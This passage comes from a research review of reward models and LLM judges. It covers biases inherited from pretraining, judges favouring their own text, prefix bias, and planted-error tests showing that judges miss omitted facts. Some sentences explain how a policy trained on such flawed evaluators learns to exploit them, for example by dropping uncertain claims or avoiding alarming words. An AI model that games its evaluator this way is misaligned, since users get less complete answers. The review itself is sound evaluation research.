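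Some of the apparent mistakes were labeling errors. For example, GLiGuard flagged a request to find a hit man, which the benchmarks had labeled safe. One of GLiGuard's fixed rules flags any text that the model assigns to a harm category, but removing that rule raises its XSTest score only from 74.3 to 75.0, so the rule explains little of the weakness.

Some decoders also overreact to alarming words. PolyGuard, a decoder with 7 billion parameters, scored 63.4 on XSTest, below the encoder GLiGuard, while another decoder, Qwen3Guard, scored 92.1. Because two decoders of similar size differ by almost 30 points, GLiGuard's score cannot be attributed to its architecture. In training, a guard with this fault would penalize a policy for harmless answers that contain alarming words and reward it for avoiding those words even when a user needs them.

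## Experiments that keep the training data and change the pretrained model

A developer who has settled on a design and collected preference pairs still has to choose a base model, such as one from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen family. To measure how much this choice matters, researchers train evaluators from different base models on the same pairs and compare the results.

### Ranking every word as an answer

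Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested evaluators with reward heads on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The evaluator scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer, and the researchers ranked the tokens by score. In earlier work with this method, an evaluator built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and one built on Llama gave them to forms of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

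Christian and colleagues measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled and tested. One list contains words for agency, meaning individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and for communion, meaning relationships (love, friends, family). They tested ten evaluators from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

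When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based evaluators ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based evaluators ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the evaluators were not simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group), was 0.40 to 0.43. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal.

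The difference is also one of degree, because both groups of evaluators averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based evaluators averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based evaluators averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list covered five moral themes. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based evaluators ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based evaluators ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever group ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. An evaluator that treats loyalty as good should rank loyalty words low as the worst thing. These three results may therefore reflect how common the words are in each base model's output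 more than any difference in values.

The ten evaluators also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, so the leaderboard comparison alone can't separate the effect of model family from that of size.

### The same difference before preference training

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the base models. They measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

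They also compared the two models over the whole shared vocabulary. If $p$ is the probability Gemma gives a token and $q$ the probability Llama gives it, $\ln q - \ln p$ is an implicit reward of the kind Razin and colleagues studied. On its own, this ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p).$$

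A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 has a log ratio of 1.8 and a score of 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, but its score is practically zero.

"Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" when the researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

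### Retraining on identical preferences

The most direct evidence comes from evaluators that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. The pairs were either the roughly 77,000 in Skywork or subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 from the larger Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, they ranked the vocabulary again after every 1,000 training steps.

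With Skywork, the gap between the two evaluators was widest at the first measurement and narrowed over the next few as they moved toward each other. The Gemma-based evaluator raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its score for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with some gap remaining. Since the training pairs and settings were identical, that gap has to come from the base models.

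With Unified Feedback, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based evaluators shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. That number was not enough for evaluators based on Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based ones and still differed from the other two after about 100,000 pairs. On Skywork, the Qwen gap didn't narrow at all. Christian and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the base models, and updating all the weights might close the gap with fewer pairs.

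A gap also remained in evaluators that another group built, again from Gemma and Llama, and trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method keeps the base model's word-predicting layer and penalizes changes that would damage the model's ability to generate text. This penalty could easily preserve the base model's leanings, but nobody compared evaluators trained with and without it on the same pairs, so how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

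### Inherited values and missed errors

These experiments measure the values an evaluator inherits from its pretrained model, not the errors it misses. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and an evaluator could favour either word and still reject every answer that recommends an overdose.

Inherited values would cause an evaluator to miss errors if a flawed answer used wording that the base model favours. If the flaw lowers the answer's score by $f$ and the favoured wording raises it by $b$, the flawed answer scores higher than a sound answer in neutral wording whenever $b > f$. To test for this, a researcher could write two replies about the headache with the same overdose, one appealing to independence ("you know your own body, so take charge") and the other to relationships ("your family needs you well again"). If Llama-based evaluators accepted the first more often and Gemma-based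 ones the second, after training on the same pairs, the inherited values would have led them to miss the same error in different wordings. Christian and colleagues did not run this test.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators from several base models on the same combined set of preferences, then tested whether each could pick the one good answer out of four. The evaluators built on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average score, 73.3 and 72.8 percent, but the Qwen-based one scored about ten points higher on mathematics and ten points lower on safety. Each figure is the best of several runs, so differences in settings could account for part of these gaps. Even so, the two evaluators clearly fail on different answers. Qwen models are also strong at solving mathematics problems, so the evaluator seems to inherit this skill from its base model.

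An evaluator's performance also depends on how its base model was instruction-tuned after pretraining. When Malik and colleagues built an evaluator on Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, it averaged 64.9 percent, compared with 72.8 percent when they used Meta's instruction-tuned version. Evaluators built on models from three stages of Tulu 3, an open recipe for instruction-tuning the same pretrained model, averaged 68.2 to 68.7 percent.

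### Evaluators that favour their base model's text

Malik and colleagues also tested whether evaluators favour text from their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had each evaluator rank them. A high rank could reflect a better answer rather than favouritism, so they compared how different evaluators ranked the same answers. Qwen-based evaluators ranked Qwen's answers higher than the other evaluators did, and the same held for Llama and Tulu. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the evaluators by training data.

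The training data also affected the rankings. Evaluators trained on the Tulu preferences, which include answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than evaluators trained on Skywork did.

This kind of preference could mean that an evaluator overlooks faults in familiar text, or that it recognizes merits other evaluators miss. Without correctness labels for the answers, readers can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right.

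### Matching the evaluator to the policy

Developers often build the policy and the evaluator from the same model. Malik and colleagues tested whether this helps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, against 17 evaluators. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table compares evaluators trained with the same learning rate for one pass over the data. Ranges in the table show the results of two runs.

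| Evaluator's base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

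The Llama-based evaluators were more accurate on the benchmark and better at choosing among 16 finished answers. Yet a policy trained against them gained 0.4 to 2.3 points, while one trained against the less accurate Tulu-based evaluators gained 5.4 to 6.3. The gap remained even with a looser penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring evaluator's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the evaluator.

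The Tulu and Llama Instruct models both come from Llama 3.1 8B and share its pretraining, so the difference between the two kinds of evaluator comes from instruction tuning. The experiment used only one policy. Llama-based evaluators might do just as badly with a Llama policy, which would mean that they are weak evaluators, not that they are mismatched with the policy. Training a Llama policy against the same evaluators would settle this.

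Mismatched training data had a smaller effect. The policy scored 57.0 and 58.5 in PPO runs with two Tulu-based evaluators trained only on Skywork, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs.

### When preference data override the base model

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about base models. They built evaluators from seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters and trained them on pairs of Reddit comments, using upvotes to determine the better comment in each pair. They then added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a comment. The evaluators processed both comments together. An unbiased evaluator should choose each comment about half the time if the two differ only in this prefix.

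An evaluator built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice preferred a comment prefixed with "I am a woman." to the same comment without it 98.8 percent of the time. When only the worse of two comments had this prefix, accuracy fell from 79 to 61 percent. So an irrelevant sentence can make an evaluator prefer a worse answer, as far as upvotes measure quality.

To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues asked the base models, without evaluator training, which response was better. Each model had its own pattern. For example, Flan-T5 favoured the prefix "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the evaluators converged, consistently favouring "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and "I am black." over the other racial prefixes. Evaluators trained on preferences Anthropic had collected between machine-written answers generally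 favoured comments with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the dataset used to train the evaluator.

The base model still affected how much damage the prefixes did. On the legal data, evaluators built on GPT-J 6B and Llama 2 7B were about equally accurate without prefixes (79.5 and 79.1 percent). Gender prefixes shifted accuracy by an average of 13.9 points for the GPT-J evaluator and 5.3 points for the Llama 2 evaluator.

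How consistently the pairs reward a trait explains the disagreement with Christian and colleagues better than the amount of training data does. If the amount of data were the cause, we would expect the opposite result, because the Reddit sets contain on the order of 10,000 pairs each, far fewer than the 77,000 that failed to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, each training step moves a reward head along the difference between the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. If many pairs differ in the same trait, the head learns that trait regardless of the base model. If few pairs do, the score depends on which chosen answers the trait happens to resemble, which the base model determines.

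Suppose training moves the head to (1, 0) in two evaluators. One base model represents "love" as (0.9, 0.1) and "freedom" as (0.6, 0.4), and the other swaps the two vectors. The first evaluator ranks "love" higher and the second ranks "freedom" higher, although their heads are identical and neither word appeared in training. This account fits both sets of results, but Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

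If this hypothesis is right, evaluators from different base models should agree about flaws that are common in preference data, such as rudeness, and differ on rare ones, such as a doubled dose. Developers could then correct a known blind spot by adding training data. Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training pairs with random prefixes, which made accuracy depend much less on the prefix and barely changed it overall. However, random prefixes remove a false cue, and to correct a missed error developers would have to supply examples of that error.

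### Questions the judge cannot answer

A base model also determines what an evaluator knows. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for critique-based judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common chat benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators judged each answer for correctness. Five of the models then judged the answers. They could reason in writing before giving a verdict, and the final verdict was the majority vote over five attempts.

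The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement between judge and experts and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to 89 percent agreement and one of 0.30 to 65 percent. The table shows kappa for choosing the correct answer from a pair. It separates questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong, and shows results with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with an expert's.

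| Judge | Right: none | Right: own | Right: expert | Wrong: none | Wrong: own | Wrong: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

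Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi 4 did slightly worse than chance. Such questions are probably harder in general, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because an expert's answer restored most of the agreement. The judges could compare an answer with a correct one but lacked the correct answer, which written reasoning did not supply.

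The reference must also be correct. When the researchers introduced errors into expert references, agreement fell below the level with no reference. References written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as expert ones if people had checked them. The check matters because 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 originally wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

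Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the judges had written those answers. Unlike the rankings of Malik and colleagues, the human labels in this study show that leniency toward familiar text includes accepting wrong answers. The result concerns models judging their own answers, and evaluators with further training may behave differently.

This finding complicates the case for matching evaluator and policy. Suppose both come from one base model and fail the same 30 of 100 questions. All of the policy's wrong answers are then on questions where the evaluator is least reliable. An evaluator from another base model might also fail 30 questions, but not the same 30. If its failures were independent of the policy's, the two sets would overlap on about nine questions, and the evaluator could judge the policy's other 21 wrong answers with its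 normal reliability. The real overlap is probably larger, because hard questions tend to be hard for every model. In the PPO experiment, matching raised the policy's average score across nine tasks, but that average can rise while errors that both models share remain.

Knowledge does not guarantee a correct verdict either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges' and experts' scores for students' mathematics solutions, describes cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points. A policy trained on such a score would receive too small a penalty, even though the critique identified the error. Judges may also respond to signs of general quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* agrees with Zhou and colleagues that judges are lenient toward stronger models' wrong answers in mathematics. It also reports that simple features such as parts of speech are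 enough to predict the judges' behaviour correctly 70 to 75 percent of the time.

### Larger base models

Larger base models produce more accurate evaluators on average when the training data stays the same. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 72.8 to 76.1 percent for Llama Instruct and from 68.2 to 72.2 percent for supervised Tulu. But the evaluator built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both 70-billion-parameter evaluators on mathematics, so size does not make up for every difference in training.

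Larger size also did not clearly reduce prefix bias. Kumar and colleagues describe Llama 2 13B as more resistant than smaller models, and on the legal data it chose between identical comments more evenly than Llama 2 7B. But the prefixes shifted its accuracy slightly more, by an average of 5.8 points for gender and 7.7 for race, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for the smaller model.

The benefit of size may depend on the type of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers, one sound and one with a planted error. On a set of pairs that at least one of seven judges had got wrong, GPT-4o chose correctly for 40.5 percent of factual errors and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for 12.5 percent. For omissions, they scored 64.1 and 62.8 percent. Selecting pairs this way lowers the scores and can exaggerate the weakness of the worst judges.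 On a smaller set built without reference to the judges' mistakes, GPT-4o still led on factual errors, by 42.3 to 26.9 percent, but trailed on omissions, by 36.7 to 51.7 percent. That set had only 30 omission pairs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

OpenAI has not published the sizes or training data of these two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Still, a larger model plausibly stores more facts, which helps it recognize a false one. To notice an omission, a judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain. It can know the missing fact and still overlook the omission if nothing in the text prompts it to look.

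## Tests with planted errors and omissions

A planted-error test starts with an answer that reviewers have accepted as sound. Researchers change one thing in it, such as a date or a step in a proof, and have an evaluator score both versions. For a sound answer $s$ and its flawed copy $f$, a useful summary is

$$D = P\big(r(f) < r(s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(f) = r(s)\big).$$

$D$ is 1 for an evaluator that always gives the flawed copy a lower score. It is 0.5 for one that guesses or always gives both versions the same score.

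In ordinary pairs of answers, the bad answer is often also written more clumsily, so an evaluator can rank the pair correctly without detecting the mistake. Planting a single flaw in a good answer removes most of those other cues. The test also needs harmless changes as a control, because an evaluator that marked down every altered text would otherwise get a perfect score.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. When a policy miscalculates a dose, the rest of its reply usually follows from the wrong figure. When a researcher instead changes a correct dose in a finished reply, later sentences may still reflect the original figure, and an evaluator can catch the error by noticing the contradiction.

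### Twenty-two kinds of flaw

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran FBI, an early test of this kind, on critique-based judges. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and then altered them, and graduate students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain a flaw from one of 22 categories and 516 contain only harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

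The five judges missed more than half of the flaws on average. GPT-4-Turbo did best when the judges had no reference answer. The table shows the percentage of flaws it missed when it scored one answer at a time, either giving only a score or writing an explanation first.

| Ability | Planted flaw | Score only | Explanation, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong calculation | 19 | 23 |
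| Reasoning | Number copied wrongly from the question | 17 | 14 |
| Reasoning | Wrong formula | 17 | 22 |
| Reasoning | Wrong units | 14 | 21 |
| Reasoning | Wrong final answer after correct working | 44 | 44 |
| Facts | Fact replaced by a similar false one | 56 | 51 |
| Facts | Fact replaced by its opposite | 57 | 46 |
| Facts | False fact added | 65 | 56 |
| Facts | Wrong name | 67 | 51 |
| Facts | Wrong number | 70 | 59 |
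| Facts | Essential fact removed | 94 | 64 |
| Writing | Incoherence | 14 | 10 |
| Writing | Grammar | 73 | 57 |
| Writing | Inconsistent tone or terms | 81 | 58 |
| Writing | Spelling | 89 | 80 |
| Writing | Wrong order of events | 90 | 75 |
| Writing | Vagueness or irrelevance | 91 | 67 |
| Instructions | More than the user asked for | 32 | 38 |
| Instructions | Wrong format | 64 | 58 |
| Instructions | Less than the user asked for | 68 | 43 |
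| Instructions | Wrong sequence | 92 | 59 |
| Instructions | Unjustified assumption | 95 | 85 |

When it gave only a score, the judge missed 94 percent of removed facts, a higher rate than for any other factual flaw. It caught most errors in reasoning but passed almost half of the wrong final answers that followed correct working.

The explanation seems to help with facts, writing and instructions. But it also made the judge change its score for 29 percent of the harmless alterations, up from 17 percent, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the judge changing its scores more often, whether or not the alteration was harmful. The explanation did not help on reasoning, where written steps should in theory help most. The judge only had to explain its score, which is less demanding than checking step by step.

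A reference answer helped much more. With one, GPT-4-Turbo gave a perfect score to only 11 percent of answers with a factual flaw and 4 percent of those with a reasoning flaw. Meta's Llama 3 70B did even better on this measure, but mainly because it was strict. It gave a perfect score to just 13 percent of answers with harmless alterations. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to judge, gave a perfect score to 62 percent of answers with a factual flaw, even with the reference.

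### When a critique does not change the score

Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned an error but the score stayed the same. To find out how often, Doddapaneni and colleagues took the flawed answers that had scored as high as the originals and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the explanations mentioned a mistake. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, because most of the explanations didn't mention one.

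A judge may identify an error in its critique but not lower the score because it treats the error as too small to matter. Rounding can also remove the penalty, for example if a flaw is worth a third of a point and the judge can give only whole numbers. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they widened a three-point scale to five points.

A reward head that scores written critiques, as in Ankner and colleagues' work, has a related weakness because it must learn how much each criticism should count.

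### Critics trained on planted bugs

Planted errors can also serve as training material, because researchers know where each one is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to critique code using inserted bugs and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, and the reviewers' colleagues preferred its critiques to those by people or ChatGPT.

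ChatGPT, given only a prompt, also caught many more bugs than the reviewers, so training on planted bugs can't explain the whole lead over people. The human baseline was limited because some reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required, though they had experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task.

### Wrong steps and missing steps

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) compared invalid reasoning with incomplete reasoning. It used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

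They tested three judges in two ways. In the first, the judge received the altered step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to name the first wrong step, if there was one. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Wrong step caught | Sound step flagged | Error reported in a flawed solution | Error reported in a sound solution | Exact step named |
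|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 | 68.0 |

When the judges checked whole solutions, they reported an error in about 90 percent of the flawed ones, but also in 40 to 55 percent of the sound ones. If a developer rewarded every solution that o4-mini passed, sound solutions would earn 0.60 on average and flawed ones 0.06, a gap of 0.54. For single steps, the gap would be 0.82. All three judges tended to name a step earlier than the altered one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

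The wording of a step also affected detection. Mathematical symbols made up 23.5 percent of the altered steps that o4-mini caught and 13.9 percent of those it accepted. A changed sign or number contradicts something specific in the earlier steps, whereas a flawed argument in prose can still sound reasonable.

To test the judges on incomplete reasoning, Mittal and Arike deleted 10 to 70 percent of a solution's middle steps and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 supplied reference ratings after seeing the original solution and the deleted steps.

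| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges lowered their ratings when steps were missing, but not by enough. Between the lightest and heaviest deletions, the reference rating fell by 1.30 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.87 and DeepSeek's by 0.61. Even with 70 percent of the middle steps removed, more than half of each judge's ratings were 3 or higher.

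These results are less certain than those for wrong steps, because the reference ratings come from a model that is also one of the judges, and people did not check them. Some of the deleted steps may have been routine algebra that a reader could supply.

### False and missing findings in radiology reports

A judge that can compare a text with the original should find omissions more easily. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a reference report alongside the report to be graded. GPT-4.1 had altered the graded report by adding one to three false findings or removing one to three real ones. GPT-4.1 then checked the changes and rejected implausible ones, but an expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found six implausible.

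The judges found most of the false findings, but every judge undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rank correlation between the number of planted errors and the number it reported was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones.

Undercounting omissions weakens the training signal. If a judge counts one missing finding whether a report lacks one or three, a policy receives no extra reward for restoring two of the three.

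Bologna and colleagues also compared two ways to turn a critique into a score. With the GREEN prompt, the judge lists the errors and a formula computes the score from the counts. With their own prompt, VERT, the judge provides the same counts but gives the overall score itself. VERT agreed better with radiologists' scores for eight of the ten models they tested. Using a formula ensures that every error in the critique affects the score, but the judge's counting mistakes then affect it too.

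More reasoning did not fix this. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus's correlation with the radiologists' scores fell from 0.441 without reasoning to 0.200 at the highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet's fell by a similar amount. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed study of omissions concerns AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a model extract the facts from each transcript. They repaired the clinician's note to include the required facts, then removed one, such as a drug allergy. They compared 293 of these omissions with 202 notes in which they had added or altered something.

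The eight basic judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it judged each note either once or eight times. All eight designs used the same OpenAI model, which did not reason before answering.

$D$ ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Poor results on omissions are unsurprising for the half of the designs that had no instruction to look for them, but the four that had one still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Two designs run on a Google model also did better on added or altered content than on omissions.

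The judges did little better than chance when they had no complete version for comparison. The most sensitive design flagged 42 percent of the notes with an omission and 32 percent of the complete ones. If its verdicts were used as a pass-or-fail reward, complete notes would score only 0.10 higher on average.

An evaluator that catches false statements but misses omissions also encourages a policy to leave things out. Suppose a claim has an 80 percent chance of being true. Including it risks a penalty one time in five, while omitting it brings no penalty if the evaluator misses the omission. Unless another part of the reward favours fuller answers, training would discourage uncertain claims even when the user needs them.

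### What restored detection

Fox and colleagues tried several simple remedies. One judge, which their company uses commercially, had a line in its prompt stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line did not help, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised $D$ only to 0.556. Taking eight votes helped slightly. An automatic search for better prompts did not lead to improvements on new consultations, at least when the judges had no room to reason.

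Dividing the task into small questions improved detection. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then marked each fact as present in the note or absent from it. The table compares this method with other changes on 131 omissions that the prompt search had not used.

| Method | $D$ on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
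| One overall score, after extended reasoning | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list and extended reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for about 30 percent of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. Reasoning alone accounts for nearly half, but it also improved detection of false content, so detection of omissions remained weaker.

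This result could be partly circular, because Fox and colleagues built the test from lists of facts and then found that a method using lists of facts does well on it. A simpler fact-checking method with entirely different prompts did about as well, which makes circularity less likely. A physician also sided with the fact-by-fact method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best basic judge. The physician coauthored the study but did not know which method had given which verdict.

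The program then has to combine the separate verdicts into one decision about the whole note. Averaging them loses most of the information, because a note has about 38 facts and one missing fact lowers the average by less than 0.03. Complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. With the threshold set so that 2.1 percent of complete notes were falsely flagged, averaging detected 7.6 percent of omissions. Flagging any note with a missing critical fact detected 20.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Both methods used the same findings from the judge, so the gap between critique and score came entirely from how the program combined them.

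One prompt from the automatic search, which has the judge list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note, also worked once the judge could reason at length. Its $D$ on the held-out omissions rose from 0.546 without reasoning to 0.669 with extended reasoning. On the full set, it caught 36.9 percent of omissions with 6.2 percent false alarms, while the critical-fact rule caught 24.6 percent with 2.7 percent. The searched prompt also cost about a tenth as much per note.

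The fact-by-fact method was weak at detecting added or altered content. Its average score had a $D$ of only 0.66 on these errors, because an invented finding does not remove any fact from the list. The prompt with extended reasoning reached 0.98. A developer who used the fact-by-fact method to train a policy would need a second evaluator for false statements.

### Why judges miss omissions

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of detecting deletions to attention. An added sentence occupies positions that can receive a large attention weight, but a deleted sentence has none. Since the weights must sum to 1, a search for the deleted sentence still returns a mixture of other text, and later layers have to detect that nothing matched.

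AbsenceBench gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning, had an average F1 of 69.6. Three models were also asked to find lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the poems and code, and each had an F1 of at least 86.

They then marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning improved from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits their explanation, but the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Two of the three models still did badly with the markers, so the lack of a position to attend to can't be the only difficulty.

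The clinical-notes experiments test the explanation more directly. Listing the facts in the prompt gives each missing fact its own positions, but the list alone raised $D$ only from 0.570 to 0.634. In Fu and colleagues' test, the original text serves as a complete list, and the models still missed many deletions. For the clinical notes, asking for a separate verdict on each fact worked much better, even though a missing allergy still has no position in the note. Models can therefore recognize an absence fairly well when they search for one named thing, but they have more trouble when a single answer must cover dozens of unnamed things.

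The order of the text may also make omissions harder for a decoder to detect. If the transcript comes first, the decoder can compare each statement in the note with the transcript as it processes the note. Checking the transcript's facts against the note is harder, because the transcript's positions cannot attend to the note that follows. Only the final positions can check whether every fact reappears, and they have little computation for this if the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. An encoder would not have this restriction. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the note first, or by training matched encoders and decoders on the same omissions.

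Extended reasoning should help because it lets a judge make the comparisons one at a time, though the judge may still not check every item. It helped in the clinical study, but less than separate verdicts did. In Fu and colleagues' test, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per text.

Mittal and Arike suggest that judges treat a text as complete when it reads smoothly. This fits the high ratings for solutions with most of their middle steps deleted. It may also explain why judges do better when asked explicitly about each item, since smooth writing doesn't show whether a particular item is present.

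Judges also have to decide which omissions matter. Two leading models barely agreed when grading the importance of clinical details (a kappa of 0.18). Fox and colleagues raised agreement to 0.66 by giving their graders written criteria. A naive version of fact-by-fact checking treated every unmentioned detail as a fault and flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. A judge that doesn't report an omission may have detected it and rated it harmless, but that can't explain the results for poems, where every missing line counted.

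Even the successful methods missed some omissions. In 57 notes, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact that the note repeated elsewhere, usually under another heading. The critical-fact rule flagged none of these notes, and the prompt with extended reasoning flagged four. Since the fact is still in the note, "present" is a reasonable answer to the question the judge received. Catching this flaw requires asking the judge whether the fact appears where a reader would look for it.

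### Planted errors and natural ones

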